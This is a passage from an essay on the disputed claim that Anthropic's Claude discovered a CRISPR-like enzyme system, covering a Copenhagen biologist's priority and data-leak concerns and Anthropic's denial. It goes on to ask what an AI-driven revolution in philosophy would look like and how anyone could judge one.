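Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing their results. He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. His group had used Claude regularly for three years and shared key findings with it. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре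 четыре года изучал*, a Russian report, says he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes. He fears that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

Anthropic denies it. In a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company said that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

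Independent discovery is a reasonable explanation. The Insider reports that, according to Mestre, both groups relied on data from the same 2022 experiment, and two careful searches of the same data may well find the same thing. Scientists also often make the same discovery at about the same time. Still, the company's statement alone isn't enough for outsiders to rule out a leak. Anthropic could let independent auditors search Claude's training data for passages from Mestre's drafts, and it could publish the exact prompts, which weren't in its report. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared the findings. If the older model found ART too, the drafts couldn't have been the source, although a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

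Either way, Mestre's four years of work mean that Claude wasn't the first to find the system, though it may have done so without help and much faster. The dispute resembles the one over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. More such cases are likely, because researchers now discuss unpublished ideas with chatbots every day. Companies that want credit for an AI discovery will need to show what the model could have learned from its users.

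Even if Claude worked entirely alone, ART is not a paradigm shift. The agents looked for new members of a known family of enzymes, judged them by existing standards, and found one that resembled a known system, which is good normal science. In the same CNN report, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. ART could still become important. Japanese researchers reported the repeats now known as CRISPR in 1987, and researchers took 25 years to turn the system into an editing tool.

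### A revolution in philosophy

A comparable shift in philosophy would change which questions philosophers ask and what they accept as an answer. Immanuel Kant brought one about in 1781. Earlier philosophers had asked how our knowledge can match the world, but Kant asked whether the world as we experience it must match the way our minds work, a reversal he compared to that of Copernicus. Gottlob Frege began another shift in 1879 with a new system of logic. Philosophers who followed him tried to solve old problems by analysing the language in which people stated them. An AI might bring about a similar shift if it persuaded philosophers to replace the question of free will with a better one, but not if it only won every argument about free will by today's standards.

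Researchers could more easily test models trained on old texts on smaller steps than on relativity. Gettier's short argument about knowledge needs no experiments or advanced mathematics, so a model with a 1930 cutoff might have a chance of finding it. Anyone can check whether an example describes a belief that is justified and true but isn't knowledge. Hints in the training texts would be a problem here as well. In 1912 Bertrand Russell described a man who correctly believes that the late prime minister's last name began with a B, but only because he mistakes Henry Campbell Bannerman for Balfour. Russell denied that this was knowledge. Philosophers could read his example for half a century before Gettier made the general problem famous, so a model could repeat it from memory without seeing why it mattered.

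No observation could confirm a philosophical revolution the way the 1919 eclipse helped confirm general relativity. The first judges would be philosophers who had learned the old standards, and they might reject the new ones for that reason. Frege's book attracted little interest when it appeared, and his ideas spread mainly after Russell took them up more than twenty years later. Sometimes only part of the profession accepts a revolution. Frege's successors dominate philosophy departments in Britain and the United States, while many philosophers in France and Germany followed Hegel or Heidegger, and no one has the authority to decide between them.

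AI systems may eventually do much of the judging, if Schliesser is right that they will become philosophy's main readers. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could develop mathematics for physics that it can pass on to other AI systems but not explain to people. They suggest measuring how much simpler such a theory makes its predictions. That test wouldn't work for a new way of doing philosophy, which would make no predictions. If AI systems all adopted one and people couldn't follow their reasons, people would have no good way to tell whether it was an intellectual revolution or a mistake the systems shared.
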